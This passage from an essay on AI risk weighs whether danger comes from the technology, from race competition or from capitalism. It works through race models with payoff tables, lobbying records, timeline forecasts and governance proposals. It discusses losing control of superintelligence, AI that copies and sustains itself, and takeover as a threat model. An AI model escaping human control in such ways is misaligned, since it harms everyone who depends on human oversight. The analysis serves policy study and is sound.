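The same calculation applies when a single system rules everywhere and nobody can leave. People who lose everything stop producing much, so a patient ruler taxes them rather than taking everything. Even a system with only one chance to steal might pay in advance for goods such as zinc if people refused to produce more than they needed to survive, since it couldn't steal what nobody had mined. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the system nor leave it,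 and the system is also impatient.

In Pueyo's market, competition among firms reduces what people receive, while in Thompson's model, competition among rulers protects people who can move. But Thompson's untouchable ruler leaves ordinary workers just enough to keep them producing, which isn't very different from Pueyo's subsistence wage. Thompson accepts that this could amount to slavery, though he thinks a patient owner would provide food and healthcare. He uses the model to argue that extinction isn't certain, not that the future would be good.

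It also depends on humans producing something of value to the system that it can't obtain more cheaply without them. If the system could run the stolen mines with robots, stealing would bring in 100 now and 40 a year afterwards, compared with 30 a year from skimming. Stealing would then bring in more than skimming over any period, and the difference would grow over a longer one.

Thompson's answer is comparative advantage. Even if a superintelligent system were better than people at mining, its processing power might be worth more in other work, so people would still do the mining. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) finds something similar in a simulated economy with fourteen human workers. When AI about as capable as an average person arrives, all fourteen keep their jobs, but specialists' wages fall by 30% and their coordinators' wages by 46%. People can stay employed alongside much more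 capable AI if their wages fall far enough, but not below what they could earn elsewhere.

That proviso matters, as the fate of Britain's working horses showed. If the land and energy that keep a person alive would earn more in a data centre, comparative advantage won't earn that person enough to buy food. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) presents another model, in which the most powerful AI agents bring no economic benefit to humans in any equilibrium. No benefit isn't the same as harm, but the contrast with Thompson's trading cases shows that the results depend heavily on what each model assumes people have to offer.

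### Evidence for the post-growth claim

Post-growth economists have evidence for parts of their general case. O'Neill and colleagues cite research showing that economic activity is closely tied to energy and material use, that extra income adds little to wellbeing once people's needs are met, and that growth in wealthy countries has been slowing for decades. They also cite studies suggesting that democratically owned and not-for-profit firms are more likely to meet real needs and respond to environmental problems. This evidence is relevant to the pollution, inequality and unemployment that AI might cause, but it has very little bearing on whether a superintelligent system would escape human control.

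Nobody has compared how safely companies develop frontier AI in growth and post-growth economies, because no country with a leading laboratory has a post-growth economy. The closest comparison is between laboratories with different legal forms. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form between an ordinary company and a nonprofit. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

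Yet by Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core plan is to build AI that improves itself, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. A better legal purpose apparently hasn't removed the pressure to race. A post-growth economist could reasonably answer that the whole economy therefore has to change, since no single firm can opt out. But an enforceable limit on every laboratory would also remove the disadvantage of going slowly, without changing the rest of the economy. Rivalry between states might sustain the pressure in either case.

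There is also very little research connecting post-growth economics with AI. O'Neill and colleagues found only two earlier papers, Pueyo's and a 2024 study that assessed one kind of machine learning by the standards of degrowth. They suggest testing different futures for AI with existing economic models that include environmental and social outcomes. Such a model could estimate how a cap on data centres would affect jobs and emissions. To test the claim about catastrophe, it would also need an estimate of how much a company's haste raises the chance of losing control of its systems, and nobody has a reliable one.

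## Whether the danger comes from AI systems, competition or the economic order

Post-growth economists want to change the economy because they think it causes much of the danger. Other writers, just as worried, think any society that built superintelligence with today's methods would lose control of it. Others blame competition for making developers rush. Some expect people to lose power even if developers are careful and AI systems follow instructions, because those in charge will no longer need human work. These explanations could all be true, but they call for different remedies, and a remedy for one problem can make another worse.

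### A fault in the technology

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, explains the danger in almost purely technical terms. On this view, a ministry or a cooperative would find it as hard to set a model's goals as a company does. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, Soares argued that the United States, China and other countries should act together to stop superintelligence. Dasdan (2026) adds in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that the winner of a race to build superintelligence would be in as much danger as the losers.

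Imagining a laboratory with no rivals, investors or deadline helps to separate the technical explanation from the others. Someone who thinks this laboratory would still lose control of superintelligence is blaming the technology, while someone who thinks it would succeed if it took thirty years is mostly blaming haste and has to explain what causes it.

### Capitalism, or a market failure

The journalist Garrison Lovely blames the pursuit of profit for the danger from AI. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he wrote that trillion-dollar companies are trying to make AI more powerful and profitable, while civil society groups hold values that often conflict with profit. He summed up the conflict as "capitalism versus humanity".

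Lovely's 2026 book *Obsolete* has a broader explanation, which he outlines in *“Sam Altman Would Hate It.” My Book Obsolete is Available for Preorder*. He describes an "Alignment Polycrisis" with four layers: people have to get machines to do what they want, people have to want the right things, companies will do only as much alignment work as helps them compete, and fear of foreign rivals makes countries race too. Lovely would stop companies from trying to build AGI. In Complex Systems' *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity*, he says they could resume if they persuaded the public and showed that their machines were safe enough. He wants more specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

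The economist James Miller is equally worried about extinction, but he likes markets and has written a free-market textbook. He uses the example of a bakery. If it is noisy, the neighbours can bargain with the baker, perhaps for free bread. If it pollutes a whole city, there are too many victims to bargain, but a government can step in. If it pollutes the whole world, governments have to cooperate, which they do badly, especially when the benefits come now and the harm comes later, and when people disagree about whether there is any harm. The risk from AI has all these features.

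Miller suggests letting AI companies collude to slow down, which free-market economists normally oppose. He acknowledges that the companies might become too powerful. Each company would also be tempted to break the agreement, especially if it could gain a lot by doing so.

### How a race erodes caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

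A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. But the cut also adds *ε* to the chance of disaster if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

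*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

If this is greater than 1, they choose full safety. With two teams and both *μ* and *e* at 1, they choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams and the same values, it is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, their chance of disaster falls to zero. A real race is unlikely to become perfectly safe so easily, but the model gives a reason to want fewer and friendlier teams.

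Knowing more about rivals makes the race more dangerous. If everyone knows everyone's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by *e*, so a team barely ahead takes very few precautions. In the example with two hostile teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

The model doesn't mention profit. The teams could be companies, ministries or armies, as long as each wants to be first.

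### Two laboratories and one prize

A simpler game with invented numbers helps show what each remedy would change. Two laboratories compete for a prize worth 100, and each chooses to be fast or careful. A fast laboratory beats a careful one 90% of the time, and if both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. There is no risk of catastrophe if the winner was careful, but a fast winner has a 10% chance of causing one, in which case the prize is destroyed and each laboratory loses 100.

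If both laboratories are careful, each has an expected payoff of 50. If one is fast and the other careful, the fast one wins safely 81% of the time and causes a catastrophe 9% of the time, so its expected payoff is 81 − 9 = 72. Its careful rival wins 10% of the time, so its expected payoff is 10 − 9 = 1. If both are fast, each wins safely 45% of the time and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, so each has an expected payoff of 45 − 10 = 35.

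| A laboratory's expected payoff | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 50 | 1 |
| It is fast | 72 | 35 |

The two laboratories face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by being fast, whatever the other does, so both choose speed and get 35, although each would have got 50 if both had been careful.

### Changing one condition at a time

A single owner of both laboratories gets 100 when both are careful, 73 when one is, and 70 when neither is, so it chooses care. Sanders's fund, as half-owner of every leading American laboratory, would have a similar interest. But the owner chooses care only because being careful doesn't shrink the prize. If careful work meant a delay that cut the prize to 65, the owner would prefer speed and its 70, because a merger ends the race between the laboratories but doesn't make their owner bear the harm a catastrophe would do to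 everyone else.

If the laboratories belong to rival governments, the table does not change. The two states face the original game, and no court above them can make either one pay for the harm it does.

Within one country, a court could give laboratories a reason to be careful by making the one at fault for a catastrophe pay damages to outside victims. If its rival is careful, a fast laboratory causes a catastrophe 9% of the time, so care becomes the better choice once damages exceed about 244. If its rival is also fast, it causes one only 5% of the time and would be left with almost nothing by being careful, so damages would have to exceed 680. A laboratory probably couldn't pay that much, because it is nearly seven times the prize, which the catastrophe would have destroyed anyway.

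Damages between 244 and 680 still help. Each laboratory then does best by matching its rival, whether the rival is careful or fast, so the two can avoid the race if they trust each other to be careful.

The outcome also depends on the technology. If researchers made fast work as safe as careful work, the laboratories would still race, but nobody would be hurt and each would get 50. Soares's view resembles the opposite case, in which care doesn't help. If a careful winner also caused a catastrophe 10% of the time, a single owner would get 70 whether it worked fast or carefully, and the only safe choice would be not to build the system.

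Laboratories that expect to compete many times can also threaten each other. Each can promise to be careful until it catches the other cheating, and to race forever after that. Cheating gains 22 once (72 instead of 50), while the lost cooperation costs 15 in every later round (35 instead of 50). Let *δ* be what a payoff in the next round is worth compared with one now, and *ψ* the chance of catching a cheat. By a formula in Dasdan's paper, the promise holds if

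(1 − *δ*) × 22 ≤ *δ* × *ψ* × 15.

Cooperation requires *δ* to be at least about 0.59 if cheats always get caught, and at least 0.85 if they get caught a quarter of the time. Inspections therefore make cooperation possible between less patient rivals. But the threat of punishment in later rounds doesn't deter cheating if the winner of this round gets so far ahead that there isn't another one.

### Whether a larger catastrophe would stop the race

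If a catastrophe meant a loss of 1,000 for each laboratory instead of 100, fear of it would make joint restraint possible but not certain, because each laboratory would do best by matching its rival. A fast laboratory with a careful rival could expect 81 − 90 = −9, compared with 50 if it was careful too. But if its rival was fast, it could expect −55 from speed and −80 from care, because its own care would cut the chance of catastrophe only from 10% to 9% and it would almost certainly lose the prize.

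*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which rivals race however large the catastrophe would be. In the game above, this would happen if a laboratory was sure its rival would race and its own care made no difference to the risk. It would then face the same expected loss whether it raced or took care, so the size of that loss wouldn't affect its choice.

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but said "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. In its model, each of two firms improves its technology until it decides to stop for good. Better technology raises a firm's profit and lowers its rival's. The more advanced of the two technologies also creates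 a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits forever.

A firm will keep working, whatever its rival does, if another month of work would raise its profits by 3% and carry a 1% risk of disaster. Once the risk exceeds the gain, it would rather stop, provided its rival also stops. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond that point, because each knows the other will follow if it stops. If they find out only after a delay, they may go further, and if the delay is long enough, both may continue until disaster is certain.

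Even a monopolist in this model takes some risk, because it keeps developing the technology until its own gain no longer justifies its own loss. Competition can push development past that point.

Fudenberg and Koh's finding about information differs from Armstrong and colleagues' because they consider different facts about a rival. Knowing that a rival is only a month behind encourages a laboratory to cut corners, while knowing that the rival has stopped lets it stop too. Inspectors should therefore probably report whether a laboratory is obeying an agreement and say as little as possible about how good its models are.

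Trust matters as well as inspection. If each firm thinks its rival is quite likely to be the reckless kind that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, faster detection can make things worse at first, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to keep going until it finds out.

The same reasoning gives some hope for agreements between states. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that governments face a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that the benefits of racing may be smaller than they look and that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race. A government that counts its citizens' lives also has more to lose than a company that counts only its own losses, so its situation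 is closer to the version of the game with a loss of 1,000, where the main obstacle is distrust.

### The Soviet Union and regulated industries

The Soviet Union's economy was not based on private ownership, yet it handled dangerous technology no better than capitalist countries did, which is evidence against private ownership being the main cause of recklessness. It built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, and it ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

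Rivalry with the United States can explain the weapons, so they mainly show that a country can abolish private companies and still race. The 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station is harder to explain by rivalry. The state had no commercial rival and owned every reactor, like the single owner in the game, but its officials had not told the operators about known flaws in the design. A single owner is careful only if its decision-makers suffer when things go wrong. Soviet managers had production targets to meet, and critics couldn't publish. Capitalist countries have had terrible industrial accidents too, so none of this shows that public ownership is worse.

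Governments at war can compete hard without a profit motive. Dasdan cites figures that put Ukraine's drone production at about 2.2 million in 2024, with a forecast of more than 4.5 million for 2025. Jamming cuts the radio link to the pilot, which gives both sides a reason to let drones steer themselves. By late 2025, some Ukrainian drones could pursue and strike a target without further human involvement once they had locked on to it. Ukraine's stated policy is that people make the final decision. War is an extreme case, and Dasdan doesn't claim that both sides would have preferred a mutual limit.

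Governments don't always race, however. A company that replaces its workers with AI keeps the savings and leaves the unemployment to others, while a government has to deal with the unrest. Companies also raise money for computers quickly when investors expect large profits. The leading laboratories are all companies, so capitalism probably makes AI advance faster, even if other systems would eventually develop the same technology.

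Profit-seeking industries have also become much safer without a change in ownership. Accidents in American coal mines killed more than 3,000 people in 1907 but now kill fewer than 20 in most years. Mines employ far fewer people and use better machinery than they did then, but safety laws also reduced deaths. Lovely himself says in the *Complex Systems* interview that the United States used to create expert agencies for new industries such as railways, radio and drugs, but that after deregulation began in the 1970s, it left software mostly unregulated. He adds that politicians who didn't understand nuclear fission still made nuclear power very safe. His interviewer, Patrick McKenzie, repeats a joke that the nuclear regulator would have acted much the same if it had wanted to stop nuclear power altogether.

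Lovely's examples support strict regulation of capitalist firms better than they support "capitalism versus humanity". The examples don't count against the technical explanation, because mine owners and regulators could learn from one disaster how to prevent the next, and a national regulator could oversee every mine in the country.

### Obedient machines and people nobody needs

People might still lose power even if alignment were solved and the race ended. "Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that institutions have served people partly because they depended on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can take over these roles, institutions can drift away from what people want without anyone intending it. These losses of influence can also reinforce one another. For example, companies that grow rich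 by replacing workers can use the money to lobby for laws that make replacing them easier.

"The Intelligence Curse", a 2025 series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares the effect of AI on a country to the resource curse. A government that lives on oil money can neglect its people's schools and rights because it doesn't depend on their work. If most of a country's income came from AI, governments and companies would have the same reason to stop investing in people. Norway has oil and remains a democracy, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. Nobody knows whether such institutions would last if AI also replaced the army and the police.

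In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) argues that industrial countries built welfare states partly to head off revolution, at a time when the rich needed workers. If machines did the work, elites would have reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to pay for a basic income. People might also stop learning difficult skills because they couldn't compete with AI, which would make them even easier to replace. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely extreme. Butterick, in *Extinction-level capitalism*, thinks AI would gradually corrode democracy even if it worked as intended and made people better off for a while. It would only have to amplify existing trends, especially the concentration of capital.

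Private ownership makes this danger worse if a few shareholders own the machines, but public ownership doesn't remove it. A socialist state with no competing firms would avoid the selection for growth that worries Pueyo, but it could still ignore citizens whose work it didn't need. Those citizens would be safer with rights they could enforce whether or not they were useful.

### Remedies that conflict

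Dasdan lists five conditions that together make a race hard to escape:

- Several actors decide independently.
- Each can advance or hold back, and advancing harms the others.
- Advancing pays more whatever the others do.
- Everyone would be better off if all held back.
- Agreements are hard to enforce.

A remedy can work by changing any of these. Deposit insurance, for example, reduced bank runs by giving depositors less reason to rush to withdraw their money. The table draws on Dasdan's assessment of the main proposals for AI.

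| Remedy | What it changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| One joint laboratory for the world | There are no rivals | Whoever runs it has enormous power |
| Sharing exceptional profits | Winning is worth less money | Winning still brings military power |
| Tracking chips and data centres | Cheating is easier to detect | Better methods need fewer chips |
| Safety research | A race does less harm | Being first still pays |
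| National regulation | One country's companies follow the same rules | Developers abroad can carry on |
| Voluntary standards | Little, unless everyone keeps to them | Breaking them still pays |

Dasdan based these assessments on judgement rather than measurement, and says the conditions may not all hold for AI. If holding back is the best choice when others do the same, verification and trust might be enough. Dasdan says a verified voluntary pause of at least a year, with the major developers taking part, would count against the pessimistic view. Anthropic's delay of six weeks or more falls far short of that.

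None of these remedies is enough to keep people economically useful. Carvalho considers competition policy a critical tool because it would stop a few companies from controlling most of the world's cognitive labour. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding competitors usually makes a disaster more likely. A government that feared both outcomes could allow only a few laboratories to develop frontier models and require them to sell access to everyone on the same terms. That would limit the laboratories' power over customers without adding competitors to the race. But the government would have to be strong enough to control the laboratories and remain accountable to people whose work it no longer needed.

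## Time, political power and the order of reforms

Two people who both blame the risk on the race between laboratories can still want different remedies. One may expect superintelligence in 2027 and think only an emergency order could come soon enough, while the other expects it around 2050 and thinks there is time to change who owns the industry. They may also disagree about whether AI companies are already too rich for an ordinary law to restrain them.

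### How much time is left

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts. Lifland and colleagues now see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, unless someone deliberately slows development. They also forecast an earlier milestone, AI that can replace the best human AI researchers, and their several methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Their main reason for the change was METR's report on Anthropic, from which they infer that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November at under 4%.

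Forecasts that shift this far in three months can also shift back. The same group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a much more cautious view, from a survey in April and May. The institute asked panellists when most of them would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it does happen, a 25% chance that it will be by 2039 and a 50% chance that it will be by 2050.

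Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Lifland and colleagues give at least a 35% chance of something more capable by 2028.

The panel answered before METR published its findings, and some of the panel's shorter-range forecasts already look slow. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a human 3.4 hours, with 80% success. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These results give good reason to doubt a date as late as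 2050, but weaker support for one as early as 2027.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it fails when AI takes longer.

### How long reforms have taken

Laws, treaties and changes of ownership have taken anything from five months to more than eleven years.

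| Reform | Starting point | In effect | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalisation of Northern Rock, a British bank | Run on the bank, September 2007 | February 2008 | 5 months |
| California's SB 53 | Bill introduced, January 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |
| Nationalisation of British coal | Labour wins election, July 1945 | January 1947 | 1½ years |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Negotiations begin, December 1986 | January 1989 | 2 years |
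| EU powers over general-purpose AI models | AI Act proposed, April 2021 | August 2026 | 5 years |
| Sweden's wage-earner funds | Trade union economists' plan, 1975 | 1984 | 9 years |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Irish proposal at the UN, 1958 | March 1970 | 11 years |

These times depend heavily on the starting point. Nationalising British coal took 28 years if counted from 1919, when the chairman of a royal commission recommended it. Scientists first warned about the ozone layer in 1974, twelve years before the negotiations began.

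Still, the depth of a reform does not reliably predict its speed. The British government took over a bank faster than California passed a disclosure law, because the bank was failing and the government had a majority in Parliament. Sweden's funds took much longer. The original plan would have required large companies to issue new shares to union-controlled funds every year, until the funds owned most of the economy. Business opposed it fiercely, the Social Democrats lost power for six years, and the version they finally passed was much weaker. A new government began winding up the funds after the 1991 election.

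### Whether short timelines rule out structural change

If Lifland and colleagues are right, a replacement for the growth economy can't arrive in time. It would require new tax, welfare and company law in many countries, and none of the examples in the table comes close to that. A law like the EU's and most of the SAFE AI Act, with its 18-month wait, would also be too late. The measures that could take effect before the end of 2027 are mainly company decisions, orders under existing law, and short statutes that rely on existing agencies. An emergency takeover of a failing laboratory might also be quick enough, though the government would still need people who could run it safely.

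On the panel's longer forecast, a reform that took until 2039 would have about an 80% chance of arriving before AGI. On Lifland and colleagues' forecast, a reform that took until the end of 2027 would have a 35–65% chance of arriving before AI that beats top experts. Someone who thought the two forecasts equally likely, and expected the 2039 reform to be useless on the shorter one, would still give it about a 40% chance of being in time. That is high enough to justify starting, provided the work doesn't distract from measures that could help next year.

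The deadline for reforms may come later than the arrival of very capable AI. Mowshowitz distinguishes that arrival from the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. If people keep control for some years after AGI arrives, slower reforms could still matter, especially those that protect incomes and political rights. Fast restrictions can also give slow reforms more time. A government that wanted public ownership and expected superintelligence in 2027 would therefore have good reason to ask for a pause first.

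### What the companies spend on politics

Supporters of public ownership argue that the public has to take AI companies' wealth before it can regulate them, because the companies can use that wealth to defeat or weaken any rule that threatens their profits.

The companies have begun to spend on politics. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Early in 2026 Meta committed about $65 million to its own committees for state elections. Companies spent less on federal lobbying in 2025, with Meta spending about $26 million and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. The industry could afford far more, since one per cent of the $119.5 billion Anthropic raised from investors in November would be about $1.2 billion.

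Barnett expects companies to lobby against restraint, as they already do against regulation, and says they could also use their own AI systems to persuade the public. Barnett cites an AI company that apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics. In July the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reported that almost all the foreign policy experts it surveyed thought governments were failing to keep pace, and that AI laboratories were gaining power relative to the public sector.

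But the companies don't all want the same thing. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

### Rules that passed and rules that failed

The industry's record in legislatures is mixed. In 2024 OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's SB 1047, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. Winter and Bullock point out that laws like SB 53 essentially require companies to publish safety policies that many of them were already publishing.

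Leading the Future's first target, chosen in November 2025, was Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Governor Hochul still signed the bill a month later, but only after cutting the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

The industry's clearest defeat came in Congress in 2025. Republicans had put a moratorium on state AI laws, originally lasting ten years, into a budget bill, and many technology companies and investors supported it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

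A rule can also fail for reasons other than company opposition. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most advanced models report their safety tests and security measures. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. None of those companies objected to the basic idea. The department abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

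Political spending seems to weaken rules more effectively than it stops legislatures from passing them. The laws that passed are mostly ones that companies could accept, which is a serious problem for anyone who thinks only strong rules would prevent a catastrophe. This doesn't show that strong rules are impossible. The bills now before Congress will be a harder test, because they would let the government block a company's main product.

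### Could a public that can't regulate AI nationalise it?

A public strong enough to nationalise the industry could also regulate it. Both require a legislative majority and a law that survives in court, and nationalisation also requires either a great deal of money or permission to take shares without paying. A company that can defeat an audit requirement can presumably defeat a bill that takes half its stock. If reformers lack the political power to regulate, nationalisation would require even more of it.

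This reply is strong, but it assumes the same people would turn out for either cause. Few voters will campaign for better audits, but many might for a yearly payment of $1,000, which Sanders says his fund could provide. A crisis can also let a government acquire shares it could never have won in an ordinary vote, as happened with Northern Rock.

Supporters of public ownership can also argue that companies keep lobbying after a law passes and need to succeed only once to weaken it, whereas public ownership removes the private shareholders who pay for the lobbying. However, a government that depends on AI dividends has its own reason to weaken the rules. A later government can also undo a change in ownership, as happened in Sweden.

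Limits on political spending would address the problem more directly than nationalisation or safety rules. But since 2010 the US Supreme Court has barred limits on what corporations spend independently on elections.

### What 272 experts said about governance failure

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and could revise their own. The survey covered 24 risks, including governance failure, which it defined as regulation and oversight that can't keep pace with AI, so that nobody manages the risks properly.

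Saeri and colleagues asked experts how much harm each risk would do by 2030, not how likely governance was to fail. The experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and 155 of them rated governance failure.

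The experts answered for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. For this scenario, Saeri and colleagues report a chance of catastrophe of about 14% for governance failure and 17% for competitive races. The other scenario assumes "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts. Under it, the estimate for races falls from 17% to 7%, while the estimate for concentrated power falls less, from 18% to 11%.

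That difference gives only weak support to the view that ordinary measures won't do enough about power, because the scenario didn't specify any policies and each expert may have imagined different ones. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which measures would work, so the study can't show whether licensing would do better than public ownership. The experts also volunteered, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried than the field as a whole.

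### Reforms that lead to larger reforms

In a 1964 book, published in English as *Strategy for Labor*, the philosopher André Gorz proposed a way to judge small steps. A reformist reform is limited to what the existing system can accommodate. A non-reformist reform starts from what people need and changes who has power, which makes further change easier. In Gorz's housing example, a government can meet a target for new homes by subsidising private builders, or by taking over building land and having public bodies build the homes. Only the second approach weakens the landowners who would resist the next reform.

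Gorz wanted to move beyond capitalism, but people with other goals can use his test. The 5% government stake that Altman suggested would change ownership but give the government very little control. By Gorz's test, a law that puts government evaluators inside the laboratories may be the more radical reform. It would leave ownership alone, but it would give the state knowledge and staff that it would need for any stricter rule, and for running a laboratory if it took one over.

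Company promises are harder to classify. They may displace laws, because legislators feel less urgency when they see companies policing themselves. Saeri and colleagues warn that competition tempts developers to press for weaker regulation or to offer self-regulation that may fail. But promises may also lead to laws, and the record is fairly encouraging. California and New York turned voluntary safety frameworks into legal duties within about two years of the first frameworks. Those are disclosure laws, however, and nobody has yet turned a promise to stop development into a statute.

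A small step clearly hinders larger ones when it forbids them. Winter and Bullock note that Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023. If Congress cancelled state AI laws without replacing them, it would be unlikely to reverse that decision or fill the gap soon.

Badly chosen details can also make a law outdated. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the threshold would have required a new bill, so Winter and Bullock propose letting an agency set and update such definitions.

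### Preparing to act without deciding how far to go

Winter and Bullock would have governments build the capacity to regulate AI now and decide later how much to use it. In "Radical Optionality" they recommend:

- mandatory reports to government, public disclosure, and eventually outside audits
- legal protection for employees who report serious dangers, even when no company has broken a law
- a permanent legal basis and more money for CAISI, the federal testing body, which has about a tenth of the funding of its British counterpart
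- better pay and faster hiring, perhaps with a reserve of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency
- security standards that protect models from theft, which companies would have to meet to win federal contracts.

They leave out broader emergency powers because, in their view, the American government has already abused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. This caution is reasonable, but it leaves a gap in the plan. They say that recruiting experts and setting up secure testing take years, and if the forecasts for 2027 are right, an emergency power may be the only one a government can use in time.

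They also argue that advocates of a treaty or a data centre moratorium should support their plan in the meantime, because stricter policies have no realistic chance of becoming law soon. That is good advice if the preparations lead to action when it is needed, but critics could reasonably worry that officials would treat preparation as a substitute for action.

### What would close the option

Barnett's "The Closing Window" lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they all wanted to, and assesses how easy each would be to reverse.

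| Could governments reverse it? | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient training; new kinds of AI; building a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing AI that can copy and sustain itself |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of chip production; training across small clusters; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; power spreading to more countries, or war between the United States and China |
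| Possible | Tampering with chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states refusing inspection; unwillingness to enforce an agreement |

Barnett recommends that governments track AI chips, keep chipmaking concentrated in a few places, develop ways to monitor what chips are doing, track what the newest models can do, and start talks between the United States and China. For example, most customers would rent computing power in large data centres instead of buying chips, so that the hardware stayed where inspectors could find it. The American and Chinese governments could begin by telling each other where their main data centres are.

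These judgements bear on whether reforms should start with ownership or technical control. Barnett considers company influence reversible and the creation of a dangerous model almost irreversible, which suggests restricting the technology before redistributing the wealth. But Barnett also thinks company influence worsens society's dependence on AI, which is hard to undo. A hospital system or an army that can't work without AI will resist any limit on it, whoever owns the companies. Delaying public ownership could also make it harder to achieve, since the companies cost more to buy as their share prices rise.

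Barnett agrees with Winter and Bullock about reporting, testing and whistleblowers. But Winter and Bullock want to avoid binding rules until the need for them is clear, while Barnett wants governments to act early, warning that nobody may recognise the point of no return until it has passed. Neither set of recommendations would stop training methods from becoming more efficient.

A government could partly reconcile these positions with the kind of automatic trigger that Bengio and colleagues wanted and Winter and Bullock also favour. For example, a legislature could now pass a limit on automated AI research that would begin when independent evaluators found that AI had doubled the pace of progress. Companies below that level would face little burden, and officials wouldn't need a new vote in the middle of a crisis. The legislature would also have to decide whether an uncertain estimate of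 that pace should start the limit or postpone it.
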